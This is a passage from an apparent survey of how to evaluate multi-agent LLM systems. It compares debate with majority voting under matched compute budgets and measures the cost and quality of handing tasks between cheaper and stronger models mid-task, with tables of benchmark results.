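One result accounts for about half of the average loss. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.99 by vote and 0.76 after debate. Without the arithmetic benchmark, debate appears to score 5.0 points higher than a single run and still scores 1.2 points lower than the vote, though a loss of that size might not be distinguishable from chance.

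Longer debates used more resources and scored lower. When every agent could read all the others, Qwen's average fell from 0.738 after two rounds to 0.711 after three and 0.705 after five. Over the same numbers of rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 0.693 to 0.679 and 0.676. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that adding rounds of discussion before the vote reduced performance, while adding agents improved it.

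Choi and colleagues model why extra rounds don't help. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally, and adds one for each answer it reads. Suppose every agent starts with 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. The five answers in a round add 3 and 2 on average, so the expected tally becomes 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. It may rise or fall in a particular group, but the average across groups stays the same. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote.

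In this model, an agent counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. If agents can recognise a good argument, the right answer will gain more weight than its share of the votes, and further rounds can help.

### Nine studies with their baselines sorted

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this scheme to 516 team configurations in nine published studies. Of 123 apparent wins over a single pass, 53 disappeared when the teams were compared with repeated samples instead. Only 15 of those 53 had exceeded 1.96 standard errors in the single-pass comparison, under his working assumption about how strongly the paired results correlate. The table gives the average difference for each kind of baseline.

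| Baseline | Comparisons | Team minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 358 | −0.032 |
| Sampled | 360 | −0.051 |
| Resource-matched | 114 | −0.012 |
| Sampled and resource-matched together | 474 | −0.042 |
| Frontier | 2 | +0.020 |

The average team in this collection already does worse than a single pass, so unequal computation isn't the only reason teams underperform. The rows come from different studies, so the small loss in the resource-matched row doesn't show that matching budgets favours teams. That row uses 96 comparisons from Tran and Kiela and 18 from Kim and colleagues' study of five architectures.

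Under the directional rule, a baseline did at least as well as the team while using no more of the declared resource in 356 of the 516 configurations. In 51, the team beat a baseline that used at least as much of the resource, and 32 of these wins come from Tran and Kiela. The other 109 were undecided. These results are based on the published scores taken at face value, so some in each group are probably due to chance.

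The two frontier comparisons come from *Multi-agent reasoning improves compute efficiency*, by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026). A debate scored 0.700, and a layered system in which models combine each other's answers scored 0.714. A vote of ten samples with comparable computation scored 0.687, and a single pass scored 0.643. More than half of each team's lead over the single pass therefore came from sampling. The teams still beat the vote by 0.013 and 0.027, but the computation figures are read from published plots and aren't matched question by question.

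Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the average of −0.042, like the count of 53, doesn't describe the field. A single author selected and coded the studies, and he chose the first five without a search protocol. One audit supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and leaving it out reduces the average loss from 0.042 to 0.029. If the baseline in a new study scored 50%, his statistical model predicts that the team could plausibly score anywhere from 37% to 53%.

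### Six team designs and what they spent

An audit of published tables is limited to what the original experiments recorded. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead ran one agent and six team designs on the same ten benchmarks, with the same model (GPT-4.1) and scoring. Each system attempted 3,302 tasks in each of three runs. The last column applies the directional rule to total tokens.

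| System | Correct | Tokens per task | Gain from the team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 | |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 | Undecided |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 | No |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 | No |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 | Undecided |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 | Undecided |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 | Undecided |

ChatEval and LLM-Debate both scored lower than the single agent despite using more tokens, with ChatEval using more than four times as many. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also scored lower but used far fewer tokens, so the table doesn't show whether a single agent limited to the same number of tokens would have beaten them.

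EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it works, is the only team with a higher overall score than the single agent. It was about 3 points ahead in each of the three runs, so luck in a single run doesn't explain the lead. But it used 27% more tokens than the single agent, and the experiment didn't compare it with a vote over several single-agent runs. A vote over three such runs would have used about 71,000 tokens per task, more than twice EvoAgent's total, so beating that vote would have shown a gain over voting. Most of the lead also comes from BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, where EvoAgent scored 94.58% and the single agent scored 78.33%. Without BBH, EvoAgent's overall lead is about 1.2 points.

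The experiment limited each run of the basic agent to 15 steps, plus 10 by a search helper. This shared limit did not equalise total resource use, because each team could start as many runs as its design called for.

Some of the extra work made answers worse. In one ChatEval run on grade-school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but made 36 right ones wrong. On IFEval, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions, ChatEval scored 85.33% and the single agent 63.08%, so a developer who tested only on IFEval would have concluded that the discussion helped.

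GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web searches and files, also produced a different ranking. Jarvis solved 46.67% with about 332,000 tokens per task, and the single agent solved 37.58% with about 460,000. Jarvis meets the condition for claiming a gain because it beat a baseline that used more tokens. However, the evidence is weak because each system ran once and Jarvis is the best of six teams. If the two systems had different results on 35% of the tasks, Jarvis's lead of 9.1 points is about two standard errors.

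### Budgets that are hard to measure

Matching a resource requires a reliable count of it, and providers don't always supply one. Tran and Kiela wanted to match thinking tokens, but with Google's Gemini models they could only request a budget, which Google's documentation describes as a guide rather than a hard limit. They therefore also recorded the number of thinking tokens that Google's interface reported and estimated the number from the length of the reasoning text it returned. The table shows the requested budget, the reported count and the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the MuSiQue questions.

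| Requested | Single agent: reported | Single agent: visible | Sequential team: reported | Sequential team: visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 177 | 84 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 637 | 354 | 599 | 721 |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 | 1,681 | 977 |

The team and the single agent used almost the same number of tokens according to the reported count. Measured by visible text, the team used two to four times as many as the single agent, and when asked for 100 tokens it produced nearly seven times its allowance. At the largest budget, the single agent's reported count was 4.7 times its visible count.

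Tran and Kiela suspect that the reported count includes reasoning that never appears in the text. If so, the visible text understates how much both the team and the single agent reasoned, and the team's text may be longer mainly because each of its calls returns a separate block. The team may also have actually reasoned more. The published counts don't show which explanation is right, so they matched the requested budget, the only one they controlled. Other researchers can repeat that comparison, but the team and the single agent may still use different amounts of the same requested budget.

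An evaluator can still reach a conclusion if every available count shows the same system using more tokens. With a request for 10,000 tokens, debate beat the ordinary single agent by 0.016 on these questions. Debate used 4,390 tokens by the reported count and 1,686 by the visible count, while the single agent used 1,687 and 359. Because debate used more by both counts, its higher score doesn't establish a gain on equal resources.

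Resources are also harder to match when a team sets its own budget for each question. A lead agent may start one helper for an easy question and ten for a hard one. If the team averages 50,000 tokens, a baseline that uses 50,000 on every question wastes some of them on the easy ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends sampling the baseline on each question until it has used as many tokens as the team did. This also gives the baseline the team's judgement of which questions need more effort. Running the baseline with both the fixed and the matched budget shows how much of the team's lead comes from dividing its budget well.

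Developers also use computation before the test, when they try out prompts and team designs. *PACE* counts this computation separately and gives the single agent the same amount of tuning. Searching through many designs can also create false gains. In a simulation with 20 team designs that had no real advantage, an analysis that ignored the search certified a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for one that accounted for it.

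### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions using a lead agent, which plans the work, and several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Anthropic reports that with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test.

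That figure is relative, and the post gives neither the scores nor each side's token use on this test. According to the post, compared with a chat, agents typically use about four times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If those averages cover similar requests, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The team's gain was measured on a different test, so the 80% figure does not show how much of that gain came from tokens. A share of variance also depends on which runs are in the sample. If every run had used the same number of tokens, token use would have explained none of the variance, however much a larger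 token budget would have helped.

According to Anthropic, teams work mainly because their separate contexts let them use more tokens than one agent could. Its example is a request to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the list among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one item at a time and failed.

A control without communication could test what the lead agent adds in such a case. A program could split the list of companies alphabetically, give each part to an independent agent, and join the results. If this did as well as the team on the same number of tokens, the benefit would come from dividing the work, and the lead agent's planning would add nothing measurable. A program can't join essays or reports this way. For those, *PACE* suggests comparing the team with several independent attempts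 followed by one model call that reads them all and writes the answer. The attempts are communicated only once, in that final call, so if the team does better on equal tokens, its additional exchanges are useful.

### When a more expensive team is worth it

Comparing systems on equal budgets measures their efficiency, but some users care more about meeting a deadline. A buyer who needs a report on 40 suppliers within an hour has no use for a single agent that takes three hours, even at a quarter of the price. An evaluator can test how well systems meet this need by fixing the deadline, scoring what each system has finished by then, and reporting the cost beside the score.

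Anthropic reports that two kinds of parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. The lead agent started three to five subagents at once, and each subagent used three or more tools at once. A single agent could also use several tools at once, so the figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from using subagents.

A team is not always faster than one agent. If all calls can run in parallel, a vote of 35 samples takes as long as its slowest sample, while a debate has to wait for its slowest agent in every round. A speed advantage is more plausible when the work divides into separate searches than when several agents discuss one answer.

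The other strong case for a team is work that doesn't fit in one context. An agent whose context is full can't use the rest of its budget, so an equal budget doesn't give it equal usable resources. Anthropic recommends teams for such work, and for valuable tasks with many independent parts or many complex tools. It advises against them when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's progress, which in mid-2025 it said was true of most programming. A team that finishes a job the single agent can't has a real advantage, provided the single agent was also allowed to work in stages from its own notes.

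Evaluators can also measure cost as an outcome and let buyers decide how to weigh it against accuracy. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, EvoAgent used 6,324 more tokens per task than the single agent and solved 3.05 percentage points more of the tasks, or about 207,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. CAMEL used 15,988 fewer tokens per task than the single agent but solved 8.06 points fewer of the tasks, losing one correct answer for about every 198,000 tokens saved. If a million tokens cost $5, both figures come to about $1. Over the single agent, a company that loses $50 on each wrong answer should prefer EvoAgent, and one that loses ten cents should prefer CAMEL.

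## Measuring a handoff from one model to another in mid-task

A developer can also try to lower costs by switching models partway through a task. Coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code have a command for this. A user may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the cheap one gets stuck, or have a strong model do the hardest part and a cheap one finish. Either way, the final score alone doesn't show whether the switch was worth making. The stronger model might have done better starting from scratch, and the cheaper one might have finished the task by itself.

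### Two directions and four kinds of handoff

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz and colleagues tested handoffs up, from a cheaper model to a stronger one in the same family, and down, from the stronger to the cheaper, on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

The successor always inherited the files as the first model left them. It also received either the full trajectory, a summary written by the first model, a summary it wrote itself after reading the trajectory once, or only a one-line note that a previous agent had worked on the task.

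Haiku took about 80 steps on bugs that took Opus 31, so a switch after a fixed number of steps would interrupt the two models at very different stages. Ganz and colleagues instead switched models at seven percentiles of the starting model's run length, from the 5th to the 50th, calculated separately for easy, medium and hard bugs. Haiku's latest switch came after 50 steps on an easy bug and after 94 on a hard one.

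### Which tasks count

If the starting model finishes before the switch point, no handoff takes place. Suppose 250 of 500 tasks end before the switch, and the handoff raises the success rate on the other 250 from 60% to 70%. The average gain over all 500 tasks is 5 points, and a later switch would shrink it even if the handoff worked equally well.

Ganz and colleagues therefore counted only tasks that reached the switch under all four kinds of handoff. They also recalculated the single models' scores on the same tasks, because tasks still running at the switch tend to be harder. Luna alone solved 63.2% of the tasks that reached one of the three earliest switch points, but only 55.4% of those that reached a later one.

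Results on this subset apply only once a handoff has happened. A developer choosing a policy for all tasks also needs to know how often the switch occurs. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) treats overall success as the share of tasks that reach a given state multiplied by the share of those that the successor completes. Suppose one model reaches the state in 60% of tasks and its successor completes half of these, for 30% overall. Another model reaches it only in the easiest 20% of tasks and its successor completes 70% of those, for 14% overall. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that reached the state would rank the second model higher.

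Something similar happened in Liu and Qian's own data. They compared a model before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on household tasks in a text game. Across all tasks, the trained version added more as a successor when it had also played the first half. When they counted only tasks that reached the handoff, the estimated difference had the opposite sign, with a wide margin of error.

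Liu and Qian also restored each saved state twice, so both successors continued from identical positions. In *The Handoff Tax*, each run appears to have started afresh, so the four kinds of handoff continued from different first halves. The cheaper model's baseline runs also didn't have to last until the switch point, as the handoff runs did. If longer runs are more likely to be going badly, this difference favors the baselines, and the measured benefit of switching to the more expensive model is somewhat too low.

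### Quality recovery and cost retention

The table gives the share of bugs solved and the mean cost per bug, averaged over the seven switch points. The single models' figures differ by handoff direction because different tasks reached the switch in each direction.

| | Claude, up | GPT, up | Claude, down | GPT, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
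| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Abandon and restart | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | – | – |
| Full trajectory | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Sender's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Receiver's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

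Quality recovery is the share of the gap between the two models that a handoff closes:

(handoff's score − cheaper model's score) / (stronger model's score − cheaper model's score).

Moving up with only the edited files recovers (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 84% of the gap for GPT. With the full trajectory, it recovers 36% for GPT and 47% for Claude. These published figures average the ratios from the seven switch points, so they can differ by a point or two from ratios calculated from the table.

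Cost retention is the equivalent measure for savings. It is the stronger model's cost minus the handoff's cost, divided by the difference between the two models' costs. It is 100% when the handoff costs the same as the cheaper model and negative when it costs more than the stronger model alone. GPT's full-trajectory handoff retains 26% of the possible saving, while Claude's has a cost retention of −285%.

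Both ratios become unstable when the two models' scores are close. In a separate test on 105 function-calling tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.3% and Sol 79.0%. One handoff scored 82.9%, four tasks more than Sol, for a quality recovery of 167%. Another scored 68.6%, five tasks fewer than Luna, for a recovery of −83%. Ganz and colleagues leave the ratio out of their detailed results when the gap between the models' scores is under 5 points.

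### Restarting and choosing at random

No handoff in the table solves as many bugs as the stronger model alone, so any gain has to come from lower cost. A handoff from the weaker model to the stronger one has to beat a restart, in which the stronger model starts over and the weaker model's steps are discarded. A restart gets the stronger model's score and costs as much as that model's full run plus the discarded steps. An evaluator can calculate this baseline by adding up the costs of existing runs.

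Claude's full-trajectory handoff costs $1.61 per bug, while restarting costs $0.90 and solves 10 points more. Without the restart baseline, the handoff would look like a partial rescue. Letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch also costs less than the handoff, at $1.12. Opus took a similar number of steps with the full record as with Haiku's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much. These dollar figures depend on the providers' prices and their discounts for text a model has already read.

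For GPT, handing off the full trajectory costs $0.36, compared with $0.51 for restarting, but the solve rate is 16 points lower. Handing off only the edited files costs one cent less than restarting, and the solve rate is 4 points lower.

Ganz and colleagues don't include a simpler baseline, which is to pick one of the two models at random before starting each task. If a share q of tasks goes to the stronger model, quality recovery is q and cost retention is 1 − q, so the two add up to 100%. A handoff with a sum below 100% costs more than a random choice that achieves the same quality.

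All eight handoffs that move up fail this test. GPT with the sender's summary comes closest, at 40% + 49% = 89%. Among the handoffs that move down, the three Claude ones that pass on some history reach 115–134%, so they are better than random assignment, but the GPT ones reach only 63–93%. For GPT, a developer could do about as well by choosing between the two models at random, although Ganz and colleagues call moving down favourable in both families.

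Results differed from these averages on the hardest bugs, where Claude handoffs moving up reached 116% with the sender's summary and 106% with only the files, though on average only about 24 hard bugs reached each switch point. The experiment switched models at preset steps, and a user who switches when the cheaper model shows signs of trouble might do better.

### Why the direction changes what to pass on

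Removing the trajectory and keeping only the edited files helps when moving up and hurts when moving down. Claude's score changes by +3.1 points moving up (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and −4.7 points moving down (−7.3 to −2.1). GPT's changes by +12.2 points moving up (9.2 to 15.4) and −5.6 points moving down, with an interval that also excludes zero. The intervals account for differences between tasks, but each configuration ran only once per task.

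Ganz and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in a weak model's record hinder a strong successor, while a strong model's record helps guide a weak one. The step counts are consistent with the second claim. When the stronger model handed off without passing on its trajectory, the cheaper Claude model needed 1.6 times as many steps as it did with the stronger model's summary, and the cheaper GPT model needed twice as many.

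The restart baseline shows how much harm came from the inherited files. When GPT moved up with the full trajectory, it scored 16.2 points below a restart. Dropping the trajectory recovered 12.2 of those points, so the other 4.0 were lost by starting from the edited files. For Claude, dropping the trajectory recovered only 3.2 of the 10.0 points lost, so most of the loss came from the files.

The stronger model might also have mistaken the earlier messages for its own. To test this, Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had written them. Its score rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so confusion about authorship explains little of the loss. The table for this test also lists the cost of Claude's files-only handoff as $0.94, not $0.81, which would make it more expensive than restarting. The other costs barely change.

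In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested another way to pass on a trajectory. The successor received it either directly in its context or as a log file it could search with ordinary commands. They replayed the first model's recorded actions to restore its files at 30% and 75% of its run, so both methods started from the same state. The table shows the share of tasks solved on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Working alone, the cheaper model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 29.2%, while GLM-5.3 solved 61.1%, Kimi K3 73.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.1%.

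| Handoff | At 30%: in context | At 30%: log file | At 75%: in context | At 75%: log file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to GLM | 51.3% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen to Kimi | 47.8% | 62.0% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen to GPT | 73.5% | 70.8% | 58.4% | 67.3% |
| GLM to Qwen | 61.1% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 59.3% |
| Kimi to Qwen | 69.9% | 56.6% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT to Qwen | 54.9% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

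On this benchmark and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the log file did better than the trajectory in context in 10 of 12 comparisons moving up and tied in one. Moving down, the trajectory did better in 8 of 12 and tied in one. The remaining three all had GPT-5.6 Sol as the sender. Li and colleagues suggest this is because Sol doesn't expose its full reasoning, so its record contains less guidance.

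These results agree with Ganz and colleagues' results about direction. They also suggest that a weak model's record does less harm when the successor can consult it than when it sits in the context at every step. But a successor with a log file may have read little of it, and showing whether the log helped at all would require a files-only condition.

The best direction also depends on when the task's information arrives. Ganz and colleagues ran 535 conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time, so only the successor saw the whole task. For Claude, moving up recovered 86% of the quality gap and retained 36% of the savings, while moving down recovered 31% and retained 53%. Only moving up beat a coin toss, the reverse of the result on software bugs.

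On 200 web research questions, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8% of the gap when it took over a partly finished search. The handoff still cost more than restarting, because taking over the search saved the stronger model only 3 of about 33 steps.

### A handoff that appears to beat the stronger model

*AgentBaton* mainly examines when to hand a task over to a cheaper model. After each turn, a small detector model reads the record and judges whether the cheaper model can take over. Li and colleagues trained the detector on 4,000 runs in which OpenAI's Codex had marked suitable handoff points. A point is suitable when the agent has tested or inspected a draft and mainly local repairs remain. Asking the stronger models to hand over at the right moment was unreliable. Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did on 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did on every task.

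Across 11 model pairs and two benchmarks, the detector lowered costs by 65.9% on average. Li and colleagues price Qwen at zero because it can run on local hardware, which makes handoffs to it look cheaper than they are. But costs on DeepSWE still fell by 67–74% when the successor was GPT-5.6 Luna, which they did not price at zero.

Scores held up less consistently. The score changed by less than 5% in relative terms in 12 of the 22 combinations of model pair and benchmark, and fell by at least 5% in the other ten.

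In the best result, Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, solved 67.3% of DeepSWE alone at $9.91 per task, and handing off to Luna raised this to 76.1% at $2.92. The cost saving is too large to be noise, but the 8.8-point gain in score may be noise. It is a difference of 10 out of 113 tasks, and it is the largest of 22 differences. GLM-5.3 at its maximum reasoning setting scored 61.1% in one of the paper's tables and 69.0% in another, an unexplained difference of nine tasks. Opus 5 alone also scored 75.2% at its second-highest setting.

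The cheaper model alone is another necessary baseline. On Terminal-Bench, Luna solved 82.2% of tasks by itself at $0.07 per task. Handoffs to Luna from Sol, GLM and Kimi solved 82.0%, 79.8% and 80.9%, at $0.47, $0.33 and $0.62 per task. A developer who compared these handoffs only with the stronger models would see that they cut costs by at least half, but would miss that Luna alone did at least as well for much less. By contrast, on DeepSWE, where Qwen alone does poorly, the handoff from Kimi to Qwen recovered 98% of the quality gap and retained 73% of the savings.

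A learned detector also has to beat a fixed schedule. Li and colleagues tried switching at the detector's average turn when GLM and Kimi handed off to Qwen. The detector scored 2.7 to 4.5 points higher than this schedule, a difference of three or four tasks, but cost slightly more. Switching at the detector's average percentage of the run gave about the same scores as the detector, but a developer can't use that schedule because it requires knowing the run's length in advance.

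### Counting the work a successor repeats

Two successor models may both fix a bug, but one may continue the work at once while the other first rediscovers what its predecessor had found. KC and Budathoki call this extra effort handoff debt. They measured it by counting the successor's events (its actions and the results its tools returned) and the prompt tokens it read over the whole run.

They interrupted an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on 75 SWE-bench tasks at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points, because not every run included a failed test. At each one, successors running three different models continued from the same files. The table gives the median number of events and prompt tokens, and the share of cases solved.

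| Successor | Files only | Full record | Free-form summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 1.63M tokens, 46.4% | 41 events, 0.81M tokens, 52.5% | 53 events, 0.60M tokens, 51.4% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 0.74M tokens, 42.5% | 21 events, 0.30M tokens, 49.2% | 33 events, 0.32M tokens, 44.2% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 3.94M tokens, 34.3% | 73 events, 1.66M tokens, 49.2% | 123 events, 2.30M tokens, 43.6% |

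The full record saved the most events with every successor. It made the first prompt about nine times as long as a summary did, but the successor needed fewer turns afterwards. It also saved more tokens than the summary with some models, but not with others.

The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the notes, but including them would probably change little. The typical record added about 80,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 tokens, to the prompt, while the summary saved a Qwen successor about a million tokens.

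A successor's run may be shorter because it repeated less work or because it relied on the record and skipped checks it should have made. KC and Budathoki found cases in which a successor followed its predecessor's mistaken interpretation instead of inspecting the files again. Counting the commands and file reads that appear in both halves of the task would measure repetition more directly than run length does.

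The solved rate also needs careful interpretation because the bug was already fixed at 61 of the 181 handoff points, where the successor only had to leave the solution intact. With files alone, about 54 of the Qwen successor's 84 successes came from these points. Devstral solved 17 more cases with a summary than without, but 13 of these came from no longer breaking finished work. Among the 110 cases that still needed a fix, its successes rose only from 15 to 18. To measure whether a note helps an agent finish a task, evaluators should report the cases that still needed a fix separately.

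KC and Budathoki also tested a note with fixed fields, one of which labelled the work as finished or unfinished. They define the label by whether the bug is fixed, but also say the notes contain nothing from the hidden tests, so it is unclear how they filled in this field. An evaluator should derive the label only from what the predecessor could see, because otherwise the note leaks part of the answer.

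The published intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the 181 cases were independent, although up to three cases come from each bug. The reductions in effort are large enough that they would still be clear with wider intervals, and they also appeared when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the cases three times.

### Checking that the history is needed and sufficient

A good note may add little if the files already contain most of what a successor needs. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than AgentBaton, uses tasks designed to depend on the history. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks and tests six receiving models.

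Of these, 739 are synthetic tasks in which the receiver continues a conversation, handles an order with tools, or reports on unfinished programming work. Li and colleagues selected them from 1,130 candidates written by GPT-5.4, using quality checks that included two on the history. To check that the history was needed, they tested a model on each candidate with parts of the history missing. Unless a task was marked as easy, they kept it only if the model scored at most 0.35 with only the final request, 0.55 with only the user's messages, and 0.85 with a recent transcript. To check that the history was sufficient, they required a score of at least 0.80 with the full history, or 0.60 for the programming reports.

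GPT-5.4 also supplied the answers and judgements for this screening, so the selection may have favoured tasks that suit it. It later had the highest scores as a receiver. The limit on scores with a recent transcript also favours other kinds of handoff, so the measured differences don't show how often a recent transcript would fail in ordinary work.

Each receiver took over the same histories in three forms: the full history, a recent transcript and a structured state. The recent transcript contains the end of the history word for word. The structured state, which GPT-4.1 prepared, lists facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work in about as many tokens as the recent transcript. Each task has 8 to 17 criteria. The table gives the average share of criteria met, followed by the share of tasks in which the receiver met all of them.

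| Receiver | Recent transcript | Structured state | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 / 44.7% | 92.8 / 52.1% | 94.5 / 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2 / 41.1% | 91.1 / 50.2% | 92.8 / 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3 / 35.0% | 89.5 / 47.2% | 92.7 / 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7 / 36.7% | 89.8 / 47.2% | 92.4 / 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0 / 30.7% | 85.8 / 42.9% | 90.7 / 53.9% |
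| Kimi K2 | 82.8 / 27.5% | 79.5 / 36.5% | 88.9 / 42.2% |

Structured state raised every receiver's pass rate by 7 to 12 points, but the full history raised it more. Compared with the recent transcript, structured state raised GPT-5.4's pass rate by 7.4 points and the full history raised it by 13.2.

The mean scores are clustered near the maximum, while the pass rates range from 27.5% to 57.9%, because missing one criterion fails a task. The means are also high because some criteria do not distinguish between runs, such as one on the order tasks that every receiver met in every run. With structured state, Kimi's mean fell but its pass rate rose, so an evaluator could report either a loss or a gain from the same runs.

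The pass rate also depends on which criteria are included. When Li and colleagues also required the order status to match in one particular field, structured state lowered the pass rates of five receivers by 4 to 10 points, and only GPT-5.4 kept its gain. These drops are uncertain for most of the five, but the original advantage disappears. The evaluator therefore has to fix both the main measure and the list of criteria in advance.

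Li and colleagues also prepared the three forms differently. On the 148 programming reports, GPT-4.1 knew the names of the required output fields when it wrote the structured state, but not when it wrote the prose summaries used as a further comparison. The recent transcript was not prepared using those names either. Part of the structured state's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from knowing which fields the report required.

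Li and colleagues checked this by comparing structured state with prose summaries on 429 other tasks, where both had the same source material and no summary was cut short. Structured state still led by 3.0 points in GPT-5.4's mean score (interval 2.1 to 4.0). Without such a restriction, equal length is a poor guarantee of equal content, because a length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries and others were padded with blank space to reach the required token count.

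GPT-5.4's pass rate was 57.9% with the full history and 85.3% when it ran with a list of the correct target values. The history was enough to work out those values, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. With the history, the receiver has to determine from a long record which facts still hold and what remains to be done.

The benchmark's other 300 tasks measure whether a receiver can find the code relevant to a bug after another agent has taken ten steps. The score, line-F1, falls when the receiver misses relevant lines or adds irrelevant ones. If the receiver names 44 lines and 41 of them are among the 55 correct ones, it scores 2 × 41 / (44 + 55) = 0.83. Structured state raised GPT-5.4's average score from 0.075 to 0.229, and all the other receivers improved.

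Much of this gain comes from what the recent transcript leaves out. On average, it kept 12.6% of the relevant file paths the first agent had come across, compared with 93.0% for the structured state. Li and colleagues didn't run these tasks with the full history, so the results don't show how much the structured state loses.

A successor can also receive a fact and act against it. On the order tasks, structured state raised the share of runs that correctly reported completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share that kept to the limit of one address update stayed at about 95%. In one task, the structured state recorded that the address update was complete, but two of the six successors repeated it. A test that covers only the successor's account of what has already happened would miss this error, so the evaluator also has to check the log of the successor's actions.

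## Measuring what is lost along a chain of written notes

Suppose eight agents investigate a warehouse fire one after another, each leaving a short note for the next, and the eighth blames the wrong device. Either no agent had identified the right one, or an agent had identified it and left it out of its note. More evidence or a better model might fix the first problem, but the second needs better notes. In real work, an evaluator usually can't tell these cases apart because nobody knows what each agent understood when it wrote its note.

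In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu studies this with small artificial tasks whose rules are completely known.

### Worlds with known rules

Each of the 56 tasks, called worlds, is a program that prints a text screen and accepts short text actions. An agent plays one "life", which ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops everything, or reaches the goal. The agent isn't told the goal. Five marks on the screen show its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches, from 0 to 5.

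One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the agent has made one further move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent must infer all this from how the lamps respond and from when its lives end.

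Yibo Liu wrote each world's rules in two forms, as a list of five to eight facts (323 across all worlds) and as a designer's note of at most 300 characters. The objects have random made-up names, so a model can't recall anything about them from training. Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, and repeating a winning sequence of actions in another version reaches the goal at most 5% of the time. A note is therefore useful only if it contains rules that hold in every version.

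A world was admitted only if random play reached the goal at most twice in 2,000 lives and a reference model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, succeeded in at least 8 of 10 lives with the designer's note and at most 2 of 10 without it. Of 60 candidates, 56 passed. This selection partly explains the large gap between the reference model's success rates with and without the note. But five models not used in the check scored at least 4.61 out of 5 with the designer's note, so 300 characters are enough to convey the rules. Several notes that contained every rule failed the check until they were reworded, which shows that a complete note can still be hard to act on.

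### Six conditions and an exact split

The experiment compares two kinds of single life with four kinds of eight-life sequence. The table lists them with the letters that stand for their average scores.

| Condition | What the agent receives before a life | What the writer of a note can read |
|---|---|---|
| No note (S) | Nothing | – |
| Relay (R) | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |
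| Relay with notes written from the record (C) | A 300-character note | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Relay of the record (F) | The record of every earlier life | – |
| One agent with memory (M) | Its own full conversation so far | – |
| Designer's note (O) | The rules in at most 300 characters | – |

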